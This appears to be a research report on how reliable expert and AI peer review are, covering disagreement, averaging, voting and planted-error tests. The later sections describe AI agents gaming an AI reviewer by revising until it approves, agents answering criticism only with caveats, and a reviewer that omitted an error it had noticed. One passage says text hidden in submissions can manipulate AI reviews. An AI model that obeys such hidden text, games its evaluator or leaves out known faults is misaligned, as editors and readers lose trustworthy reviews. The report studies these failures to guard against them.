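Some disagreements may not need a meeting. Before any discussion, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her own ratings of the test critiques, and their average distance from the group's final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had AI ratings to compare with, but found that rechecking itself helped much more. Her ratings were part of the final average, so both distances are understated. Still, asking each expert to recheck the disputed passage before they meet takes little effort and may correct many of the misreadings.

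### When a panel agrees only with itself

Research on grant review shows that discussion can make a panel's members agree more with each other without bringing them closer to other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), individual reviewers of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Panels that talked more about the scores converged more. TASTE may show a weaker version of this pattern, since discussion didn't bring the two pairs closer overall.

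Social pressure is one explanation. Three members of such a panel usually read an application in detail and announce their scores. These announcements anchor the other members' scores, according to *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019).

Panels of this kind may also change few decisions relative to their cost. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes the funding decision for only 10–13% of proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Initial agreement isn't always poor, however, and was high in that paper's own data on European research grants.

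### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is designed to let experts learn from each other while limiting the pressure to conform. In the Delphi method, as *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods* describes it, experts first judge alone. They then see a summary of everyone's judgements and judge again, for one or more rounds, before the organiser combines the results mathematically.

In the IDEA method (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts study the question and score it privately, discuss their reasons, and then score it again. The organiser combines the second scores. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used this method to choose among emerging issues. Its participants scored anonymously in both rounds and tried to agree on what terms meant, but they didn't try to reach a consensus. Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA.

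The best evidence for these methods comes from predictions that people can later check. The repliCATS project uses a modified Delphi procedure to predict whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* reports that the procedure classified 84% of findings correctly in a validation study, and that experts assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants made more accurate predictions overall when they could learn from others and update their judgements. Their accuracy was comparable to the best results from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome.

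That is stronger support than convergence alone, because the predictions were checked against what happened. But whether a finding will replicate is a narrower question than whether an agent's draft is worth having. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends the approach for journals, but its authors helped develop IDEA, so they aren't neutral. The hypothetical group could easily try it, because its plan already allows two hours of discussion per reviewer and a private second score would add only minutes.

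### Narrower experts and written criteria

Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow areas, because the TASTE researchers sometimes judged work outside their areas. A specialist is more likely to know the earlier literature and to have seen a technique fail. Confident researchers agreed with each other more, which fits this advice, although people can also feel confident without being expert. But specialists may share the same training and blind spots, and if each of the group's four experts covers a different field, no draft can have two specialist reviewers.

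Written criteria help more with some questions than with others. The TASTE researchers had detailed instructions that described what each score meant, and still started at 53%. The HLER graders also used written criteria and reached an average kappa of 0.67. Their material was more varied, but their questions were also more concrete. For instance, Zhu and colleagues asked them whether a study relied on variables that didn't exist, or whether the coefficients in the text matched the output of the analysis. The TASTE researchers had to give an overall score, and their instructions let them give more weight to the idea or the method, depending on the area.

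Reviewers who choose their own weights for the criteria can reach opposite verdicts even when they agree on every score. Suppose two experts both give a draft 4 for importance and 2 for novelty, and the group accepts drafts that score at least 3. An expert who puts three-quarters of the weight on importance gets 3.5 and accepts the draft, while one who puts three-quarters on novelty gets 2.5 and rejects it. Fixing the weights in advance removes this split, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. The organiser has chosen the priorities, and anyone who disagrees with that choice should be able to see it.

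### Averaging more reviewers

If reviewers make different random errors, averaging their scores cancels some of them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score and *k* is the number of reviewers. With *r* at 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, the combined score of three reviewers has a reliability of 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61. The table is based on three days per review and the group's 40 expert-days a month.

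| Reviewers per draft | Reliability of the average | Expert-days per draft | Drafts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 12 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 24 | 1.7 |

The first few extra reviewers improve reliability the most. Going from one reviewer to three raises it by 0.27, while going from four to eight raises it by only 0.13 and halves the number of drafts the group can review. With eight reviewers per draft, the group would finish fewer than two drafts a month and would need four more people.

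Many more reviewers are needed when each one is less reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from several studies of grant review. At 0.21, eight reviewers reach a combined reliability of only 0.68, and reaching 0.80 takes about 15. The formula also helps explain why averaging two scores did so little in TASTE, where the original judgements agreed only slightly more often than chance.

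The formula assumes that reviewers are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. If all eight overlook the same flaw, their average will be reliable but wrong. Discussion can also spread one person's mistake to the others, so their errors no longer cancel out. Organisers who use the formula should therefore apply it to scores the experts gave alone.

Averaging reviewers' judgements suits a question of degree, such as how important a result is. It makes little sense for a proof, because if one expert shows that a step fails, the proof is invalid even if two others accepted it.

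### Votes and third readers

A majority vote has a similar weakness. The HLER graders used one, and with three people and a pass-or-fail question, it always produces a verdict. It also improves accuracy when each expert is usually right. If three experts are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Majority voting does harm when most experts would miss an error. Suppose each expert has a 40% chance of spotting a certain flaw. A majority of three will spot it only 35% of the time, which is worse than one expert working alone, but the chance that at least one of the three spots it is 78%. A group that wants to catch errors should therefore check each specific objection, even if only one reviewer raised it. Some objections will turn out to be wrong, but checking them usually takes far less time than another full review.

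This also affects how to use a third reader. If the experts disagree about whether a step in a proof holds, the third reader needs both arguments and can go straight to that step. If they disagree about a draft's overall merit, the third reader should score it before seeing their reviews, to avoid anchoring on either one.

How much a third reading reduces capacity depends on whether the reader repeats the full review or checks only the disputed point. If reviewers disagree on a third of the drafts and each of those gets another three-day review, the average rises from seven expert-days per draft to eight, and capacity falls from 5.7 drafts a month to five. If the third reader needs only half a day to check the disputed point, capacity falls only to about 5.6.

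Only some differences in scores deserve this attention. If the group's marks out of 10 have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.34, two reviewers will be at least two points apart on about a quarter of the drafts. Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, propose using the intraclass correlation to identify proposals whose reviews differ enough to need discussion. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when ratings in the middle of their scale differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. The group could reserve its meetings for large gaps, specific claims of error, and cases where the difference changes the decision.

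### Is disagreement noise or information?

Baig and colleagues say in their summary of the study that they looked for cases where people agree, because human judgement was their only source of correct answers. They also set aside judgements from four of the researchers on 24 further questions, which they considered lower in quality because agreement was much lower. That is sensible if disagreement mostly comes from haste or misreading, but if people had good reasons to disagree about those proposals, the low agreement was an accurate result.

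Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that disagreement should be treated as information. Three psychiatrists used a shared, calibrated rubric to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their scores was only 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. In interviews, one psychiatrist described putting safety first, another described giving more weight to keeping the person engaged, and the third to cultural context.

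Jafari and colleagues call averages of such scores "arithmetic compromises". Suppose one psychiatrist rates a response 1 out of 5 because it doesn't direct the person to urgent help, and another rates it 5 because it keeps the person talking. The average of 3 suggests a mediocre response, which is neither expert's opinion. It also hides that someone needs to decide whether this system should favour immediate referral or conversation.

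A consistent difference between reviewers isn't always informative. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but some of that could be because some of them score more harshly than others, a difference an organiser can subtract. People can also give a principled explanation afterwards for a score they chose quickly. With only three psychiatrists, the study shows that such disagreement can occur but not how common it is among experts.

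The evidence doesn't fully support either careless error or principled difference as the main cause of disagreement. Discussion didn't bring the separate TASTE pairs closer together overall, as it should have if most disagreement were careless error. But Cooper's ratings moved a good deal when she rechecked them, which should be rare if most disagreement were principled. A group can test its experts by asking them to score a few drafts again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores. If an expert's two scores differ as much as two experts' scores do, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging is reasonable. If experts repeat their own scores but keep differing from each other, a decision-maker should see both opinions and the reasons for them.

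Sometimes a decision-maker needs to know that analyses disagree even when reviewers find nothing wrong with them. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes AI agents that analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training gave 120 judgements on 40 of the analyses, without knowing that an AI had produced them. They found no major methodological errors in most of these analyses, including some on each side of every question. Someone who saw only one approved analysis would not know that an equally acceptable one had reached the opposite conclusion.

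The group could publish the disagreement with little effort by attaching a short note to the draft. The note would give each expert's verdict on correctness, novelty and significance, the point they dispute, and the evidence that would change their minds. But readers in a hurry may pick the verdict they like, and a mistaken objection may look as credible as a sound one. The experts should therefore check the factual points first and publish only the disagreements that remain.

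If the group's roughly 24 splits a year had the same causes as those in TASTE, about nine would come from misreadings, missed literature or unclear text and instructions, and ten or eleven from different expectations or priorities. Finished drafts contain results, so they may leave less room for different expectations, but they are also much longer and easier to misread. When the dispute is about priorities, the person who runs the project should decide what to do with the draft and record the reason, since a third expert would only add another set of priorities.

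## Adding AI reviewers

If a third full review is used to settle a split verdict, it takes an expert three days and costs $3,600 at $150 an hour. An AI review can cost less than a dollar and arrive within a day, so the hypothetical group could afford several for every draft. The expert time saved depends on what the group lets the AI reviewer decide.

### Four roles

An AI reviewer can choose which drafts the experts see. It can write an extra report for the experts to consider alongside their own reading. It can check specific claims, for example by searching for a counterexample to a theorem. Or it can review drafts in place of the experts, who then only audit some of its verdicts.

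The table gives rough figures for the group's 40 drafts and 40 expert-days a month, assuming that the filter passes 11 drafts and that an expert needs two hours to consider an AI review and one hour to confirm a reported fault.

| Role | Expert work that remains | Expert-days a month | Drafts an expert reads in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | Review the 11 drafts that pass and two that fail | 39 | 13 |
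| Extra reviewer | Review each draft and consider the AI's objections | 39 | 12 |
| Checker of specific claims | Confirm one reported fault in each of 40 drafts, then review as many as possible | 38 | 11 |
| Replacement | Audit three random drafts | 9 | 3 |

Only replacement frees much expert time. The other roles mostly change which drafts the experts read and what they notice.

The filter's pass rate comes from *MLReplicate* (2026), a comparison of systems that do machine-learning research. AI reviewers accepted ten of 37 AI-generated papers. Three people then reviewed each of those ten and were markedly more critical than the AI reviewers. Nobody reviewed the papers the AI reviewers rejected, so we don't know how many of those were good. The group should therefore also read a few drafts that fail the filter.

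Other comparisons also found AI reviewers more generous than people. Human reviewers gave the FARS papers an average of 3.23 out of 10, and 11.4% of the papers reached 6 or more. Tang and colleagues describe the human reviewers as markedly stricter than their AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *Agon* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave manuscripts from the spatial data science agent NORA much higher scores than human experts did. When AI reviewers screen drafts for experts, this generosity wastes expert time on weak drafts but loses few good ones. It does more harm when AI reviewers replace the experts, because nobody is there to stop the weak drafts.

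AI is well suited to checking specific claims when a person can confirm the answer quickly. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from mathematics preprints and searched for counterexamples. An expert can test a counterexample directly, without following the whole proof.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
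|---|---|---|
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 28% | 22% |
| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |

The fall is probably due to authors running such checks themselves before posting. Another possibility, which matters more to a group that reviews agents' work, is that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated and a model finds it harder to spot errors in an AI's argument. The fall in major errors is also uncertain, since 1.5% of 137 papers is only two. When the model finds no counterexample, the theorem may still be false.

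### One AI review for every AAAI paper

In a 2025 conference trial, AAAI ran the first large test of AI as an extra reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The review gave no score or recommendation, and the organisers did not remove any human reviewers.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own review. The organisers inspected results from a first batch before processing the rest. Generating all the reviews took less than a day. Each cost under $1, and OpenAI covered the cost by donating computing credits.

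Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, which were emphasis on minor issues (by 0.38 points), technical errors in the review itself (0.22) and, slightly, wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

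Many committee members thought AI and human reviewers noticed different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found a problem that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

People chose whether to answer the survey, and they knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors were also more enthusiastic than committee members. The trial shows that AI reviews are affordable at this scale and that many people find them useful, but not that the conference made better decisions.

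An earlier trial at ICLR gave AI feedback to the reviewers instead of the authors. According to *Agon*, 26.6% of 18,946 reviewers revised their reviews, which became longer and more specific, but acceptance rates didn't change significantly. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports the conclusion of James Zou, a computer scientist who has tested AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews, that AI is very good at spotting gaps but judgement calls still require people.

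### What 45 scientists thought of AI criticisms

Survey answers about a whole review can hide a mixture of good and bad points. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists in the physical, biological and health sciences rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers, which took 469 hours. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

The human criticisms came from the journals' published peer reviews. The AI ones came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each running as an agent that could search the web and open the paper's supplementary files and code. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so the agents couldn't look up the published paper or its reviews.

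The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

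| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points mattered more. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's points was wrong or unclear, compared with one in 13 of the best human reviewer's. If GPT-5.2 made five points about each of the hypothetical group's 40 drafts, about 28 of the 200 points would be wrong or unclear, and an expert would have to find them.

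On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models did not. The scientists' overall opinions were a little less favourable. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's in 49% of cases. For each of the other two models, the figure was less than a third.

The comparison may favour the AI reviewers because they could make at most five points per paper, while human reviewers had no limit. A reviewer who lists only the five most important problems will have a higher share of significant ones. In total, the best humans' points received 544 ratings that were good on all three criteria, and GPT-5.2's received 259. But a later test suggests the limit was not the main reason for the AI's high scores. When the team let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 points, another model still rated about 95% of them as good.

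About a quarter of the points AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review of the same paper, and 82% of those points were correct. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, while another human raised 26%. Replacing one of several human reviewers with an AI would therefore not make the reviews much more alike, but replacing all of them would. Three AI reviewers together criticised most of the same parts of a paper as the humans did, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

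### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The scientists' written comments mentioned weaknesses of the AI reviews 260 times, and Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds. Five kinds account for nearly three-quarters of them:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Saying that something was missing when the paper contained it | 37 |
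| Several AI reviewers making the same point | 28 |
| Vague or wordy criticism without a clear request | 24 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for giving too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. That was true, but the collaboration keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. An expert in the field called the comment irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction for that bias and included an equation.

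An organiser can handle these two kinds of mistake differently. A second model or a junior colleague could check whether the AI overlooked a passage, because anyone with the paper can look for it. Judging whether a demand is reasonable for the field takes a specialist, which is more expensive.

The AI reviewers' most common strengths were checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and reading the submitted code (28). One scientist was impressed that an AI had checked the code behind a paper's equations, and said they rarely do this themselves because it takes too long. Checking code may be the most useful thing an AI reviewer can add for drafts by agents, because the text and code in those drafts often don't match.

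These results come from human-written papers that Nature-family journals later published, so the AI reviewers may do better or worse on an agent's drafts. The models are also no longer the latest.

### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026) make a stronger claim for AI in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that gives university faculty feedback on drafts before submission. The service pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper and help the author improve it. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

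Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it worked from the manuscript and the instructions that the human reviewers had received. The second time, it had a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

AI also did most of the judging. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews of each paper, and former editors of major journals compared a sample of them. Neither the model nor the editors were told which review an AI had written. GPT-5.5 first listed the topics a review should cover, using only the paper, so that the reviews couldn't influence the list.

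Hiding the labels doesn't fully blind an AI judge, because models can give higher marks to writing in an AI style. To test for this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, in case fluent but poorly grounded reviews were getting high marks. They report that the AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion, contained no invented sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

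That last result seems to conflict with the Nature-family study, where the best human reviewers were correct more often than the AI ones. The reason may be a newer model, or that the two studies counted errors differently. A check against the manuscript would catch the false claim that the air pollution paper ignored a bias. It would not catch the unreasonable demand for details in the CERN paper, because the manuscript did lack them and it took a physicist to object to the demand.

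King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or what would happen if many journals switched to AI reviews. The rapidPeer reviewers gave advice and were told not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the comparison is weak evidence about decisions to accept or reject. One review can also do better than another on every topic even if both miss an error that invalidates the paper.

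### Two journals, two answers

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know who had written each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

The cardiology study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used 40 manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected, with 77 human reviews from the journal's records. Two editors' opinions about 40 manuscripts are limited evidence, and editors at another journal might value different things.

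The two results are compatible because they concern different qualities. A set of human reviews can contain a wider range of points while each AI review is clearer and better organised. The same difference appears in the Nature-family study, where human reviewers rarely repeated each other but their individual points were less likely to be good on all three criteria. A group that wants clear advice on each draft has good reason to use AI reviews, but it should keep human reviewers as well if it wants to find as many different problems as possible.

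### Nine judges, two votes

The group could afford to run nine AI reviews and take a majority vote, but this would help much less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth comes from a standard formula:

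effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Three would be worth 1.7 votes, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. When all nine members gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

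Judging two sentences is very different from judging a research paper, and some of the models were old. The answer counted as correct was also only the majority opinion, so some shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But AI reviewers also overlapped more than humans did when reviewing Nature-family papers: about 21% of the pairs of points from two different AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two humans. Some of that overlap is harmless, since two good reviewers should both notice an obvious flaw.

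Adding AI reviewers doesn't catch more errors if they all miss the same ones. They may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the draft. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites evidence that models rate their own output more favourably, and recommends using a reviewer model that comes from another developer and hasn't seen the author's working notes. This makes the reviewer's errors less correlated with the author's, but not independent. Proof checkers, code reruns and human experts add more than another AI reviewer because they fail in different ways.

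### Choosing which research is worth doing

AI reviewers have so far done worse at judging whether an idea is promising than at finding faults in a finished paper. In the TASTE benchmark, a model reads two AI safety proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experts. The other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

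With 92 pairs, even the 60% is only narrowly better than chance. The benchmark also includes only pairs that a confident researcher found easy to rank. It therefore shows that models miss some clear preferences, but not that experts judge the average proposal well.

Two of the mistakes matter to anyone who uses these models to rank drafts. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question in its prompt, despite instructions not to. Without that question, their accuracy on 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

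The group can reduce the order effect by running each comparison twice, swapping the order of the drafts the second time, and treating a changed answer as a tie. More thinking time may also help. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, although it was the only model that improved consistently with more effort. Newer models may do better, but the group would have to test them before letting them decide what experts read.

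### Fooling an AI reviewer

An author can also deliberately mislead an AI reviewer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites research showing that text hidden in a submission can manipulate a model's review. Human readers never see this text, so a sensible precaution is to give the model only what is visible on the page. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) presents AI as a possible remedy for the crisis in peer review, but one that brings its own problems.

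Agents that revise a draft until an AI reviewer approves it may fix real faults, or they may just learn what the reviewer likes, even if no one intends to cheat. The group can't tell which happened from that reviewer's score, so it needs a separate reviewer whose comments the agents never receive.

### ScientistTwo's mixed review

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used this safeguard in *ScientistTwo*. Their system, built mostly at Google, starts from a problem in a published machine-learning paper and tries to improve on the published method. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems and wrote a paper about each success, at an average cost of about $3,800.

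An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises each draft, and the system runs more experiments to answer the criticism. This is better than what agents did in the shadow evaluations, where they mostly answered AI reviewers by adding caveats. Nam and colleagues then scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revisions. ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the 86 papers, and the Stanford reviewer accepted 72%.

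The results for 49 of the papers show how the two reviewers' verdicts came apart:

| Rounds of review and revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 24 |
| One | 39 | 36 |
| Two | 46 | 34 |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, since both reviewers accepted many more. After the second round, only ScholarPeer accepted more. A group that saw just ScholarPeer's verdicts would have thought the second round had helped too.

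Nine experienced human reviewers scored 33 of the 86 papers on a scale where 3 meant as good as an accepted human paper. The average was 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of benchmarks and comparison methods, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. These results are much better than those from the human reviews of FARS papers, but the system's own builders organised this evaluation, and it used different questions.

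People scored all 33 papers that started from NeurIPS problems, so nobody could have picked out the best ones within that set, but the 33 were not a random sample of all the papers. The 53 papers that people didn't score came from other conferences, and 49 of them started from ICML papers that had earned special recognition. The separate AI reviewer accepted human and ScientistTwo papers about equally often in the NeurIPS set (76% each), but in the ICML set it accepted 97% of the human papers and only 69% of ScientistTwo's. The parity that people found may therefore not extend to the papers they didn't read.

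Reading the other 53 of the 86 would take 159 expert-days, at three days each, so some form of sampling makes sense. Choosing the 33 at random would have taken the same expert time and supported a conclusion about the whole collection.

### When an AI reviewer can act alone

One common test of an AI reviewer is whether it agrees with human decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its Automated Reviewer matched conference decisions about as well as the two NeurIPS committees matched each other in 2021. That is a low standard, since one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, one of which may be wrong.

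*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes testing AI reviewers more directly by having experts check a random sample of the claims the reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then let AI reviewers act alone on the kinds of results they judge at least as well as people do, and return a kind of result to experts if a later audit finds too many errors.

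The hypothetical group could run the comparison in five steps:

1. Pick drafts at random from both those the AI accepted and those it rejected.
2. Have two experts review each draft without seeing the AI's review.
3. Compare the AI with each expert, and the experts with each other, separately for correctness, novelty and significance.
4. Give each disputed point to another expert, who decides who was right without knowing which side the AI took.
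5. Publish the number of drafts, the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and the exact model, instructions and date.

Comparing experts with one another matters because an AI reviewer would replace someone who also makes mistakes. If the AI wrongly accepts 8% of drafts and a single expert wrongly accepts 10%, replacing the expert may be reasonable. But if the AI's figure comes from only a dozen drafts, its true rate could be several times higher. Ruling out a serious-error rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 reviews without a serious error.

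Whether an AI reviewer can work alone will probably depend on the judgement. It might be reliable enough to check by itself whether a draft's numbers match its code, while experts still decide whether the result matters. Experts' opinions are a weak standard for significance, so *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests comparing verdicts on significance with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result. Drafts that a lot of other work depends on should meet a stricter limit than the rest.

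Repeating the whole audit for every new AI reviewer would use up the group's expert time. The group can avoid most of this work by keeping the drafts its experts have already judged and running each new AI reviewer on them. Experts then only need to look at objections that nobody has raised before. Kim and colleagues built a public benchmark from their scientists' ratings so that nobody has to repeat 469 hours of work for each model.

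A stored set of reviewed drafts gets less useful over time. If the set is public, new models may have seen it in training, and old drafts don't contain the mistakes that newer agents make. The group should keep its set private and add a few newly reviewed drafts every month. It should also repeat the comparison when it changes the agents that write the drafts, even if the reviewer stays the same, because a reviewer that caught the old agents' errors may miss the new agents' errors.

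## Testing whether the review catches errors

When the hypothetical group tests an AI reviewer, it treats its experts' verdicts as correct. If the experts miss an error, an AI reviewer that also misses it will appear to have done well. To find out how often this happens, the group needs a standard that doesn't depend on the same experts.

### How agreement can hide missed errors

Suppose a draft contains a serious error and each of two experts has a 30% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, both notice it 9% of the time and both miss it 49% of the time. They therefore agree 58% of the time, and in about five out of six of those cases both have missed the error.

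Now suppose the two experts have the same training and notice exactly the same errors. Their agreement rises to 100%, but each still misses 70% of the errors, so the chance that at least one of them catches a given error falls from 51% to 30%.

An organiser can check reviewers' judgements against an outside standard in three ways. The first is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. The second is to wait and see whether results hold up when other people repeat or use them. The third applies when the reviewers judged a proposal, and is to have somebody carry out the research and compare the outcome with the original scores.

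### Planted errors

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest test with human reviewers. The researchers sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

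Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. A favourable review was therefore weaker evidence of a careful reading than an unfavourable one.

These counts may understate what reviewers saw. In an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors, no reviewer reported more than five. One reviewer later explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. A reviewer who stops there has done the job, even though he is scored as missing five errors. This doesn't excuse the reviewers who missed the biased assignment and let the paper through.

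More recent tests have used AI reviewers:

| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* reviewers | Nine major errors in each of three medical papers | 29%, 30% and 33% |
| Litvak | AI models and two commercial tools | 100 in ten psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | AI reviewers | 177 in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers | Best on one type of error, "general issues": 82% and 84% |
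| *ProReviewer* | AI reviewers | One in each of 115 papers | Best: 27% |

The results vary so much partly because the studies tested different kinds of errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) used errors of reasoning that changed a finding, a result or a conclusion, and counted one as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. Sometimes the system noticed the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its errors from subtle to blatant, and three of the stronger systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones. Two systems built to review machine-learning papers found under 3% of the errors in those papers, so a group can't assume that a specialised tool works.

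Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that the systems, taken together, caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, made by removing information from the paper. A reviewer can notice a wrong number by reading it, but has to know what belongs in a paper to notice an omission. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything.

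None of these studies gave the same papers to human and AI reviewers, so they don't show which reviewers are better. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real deficiencies in reports of medical trials.

Training has done little to help. The *BMJ* reviewers who attended a workshop or used a self-taught course found only slightly more errors than those who did neither. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the estimate is imprecise.

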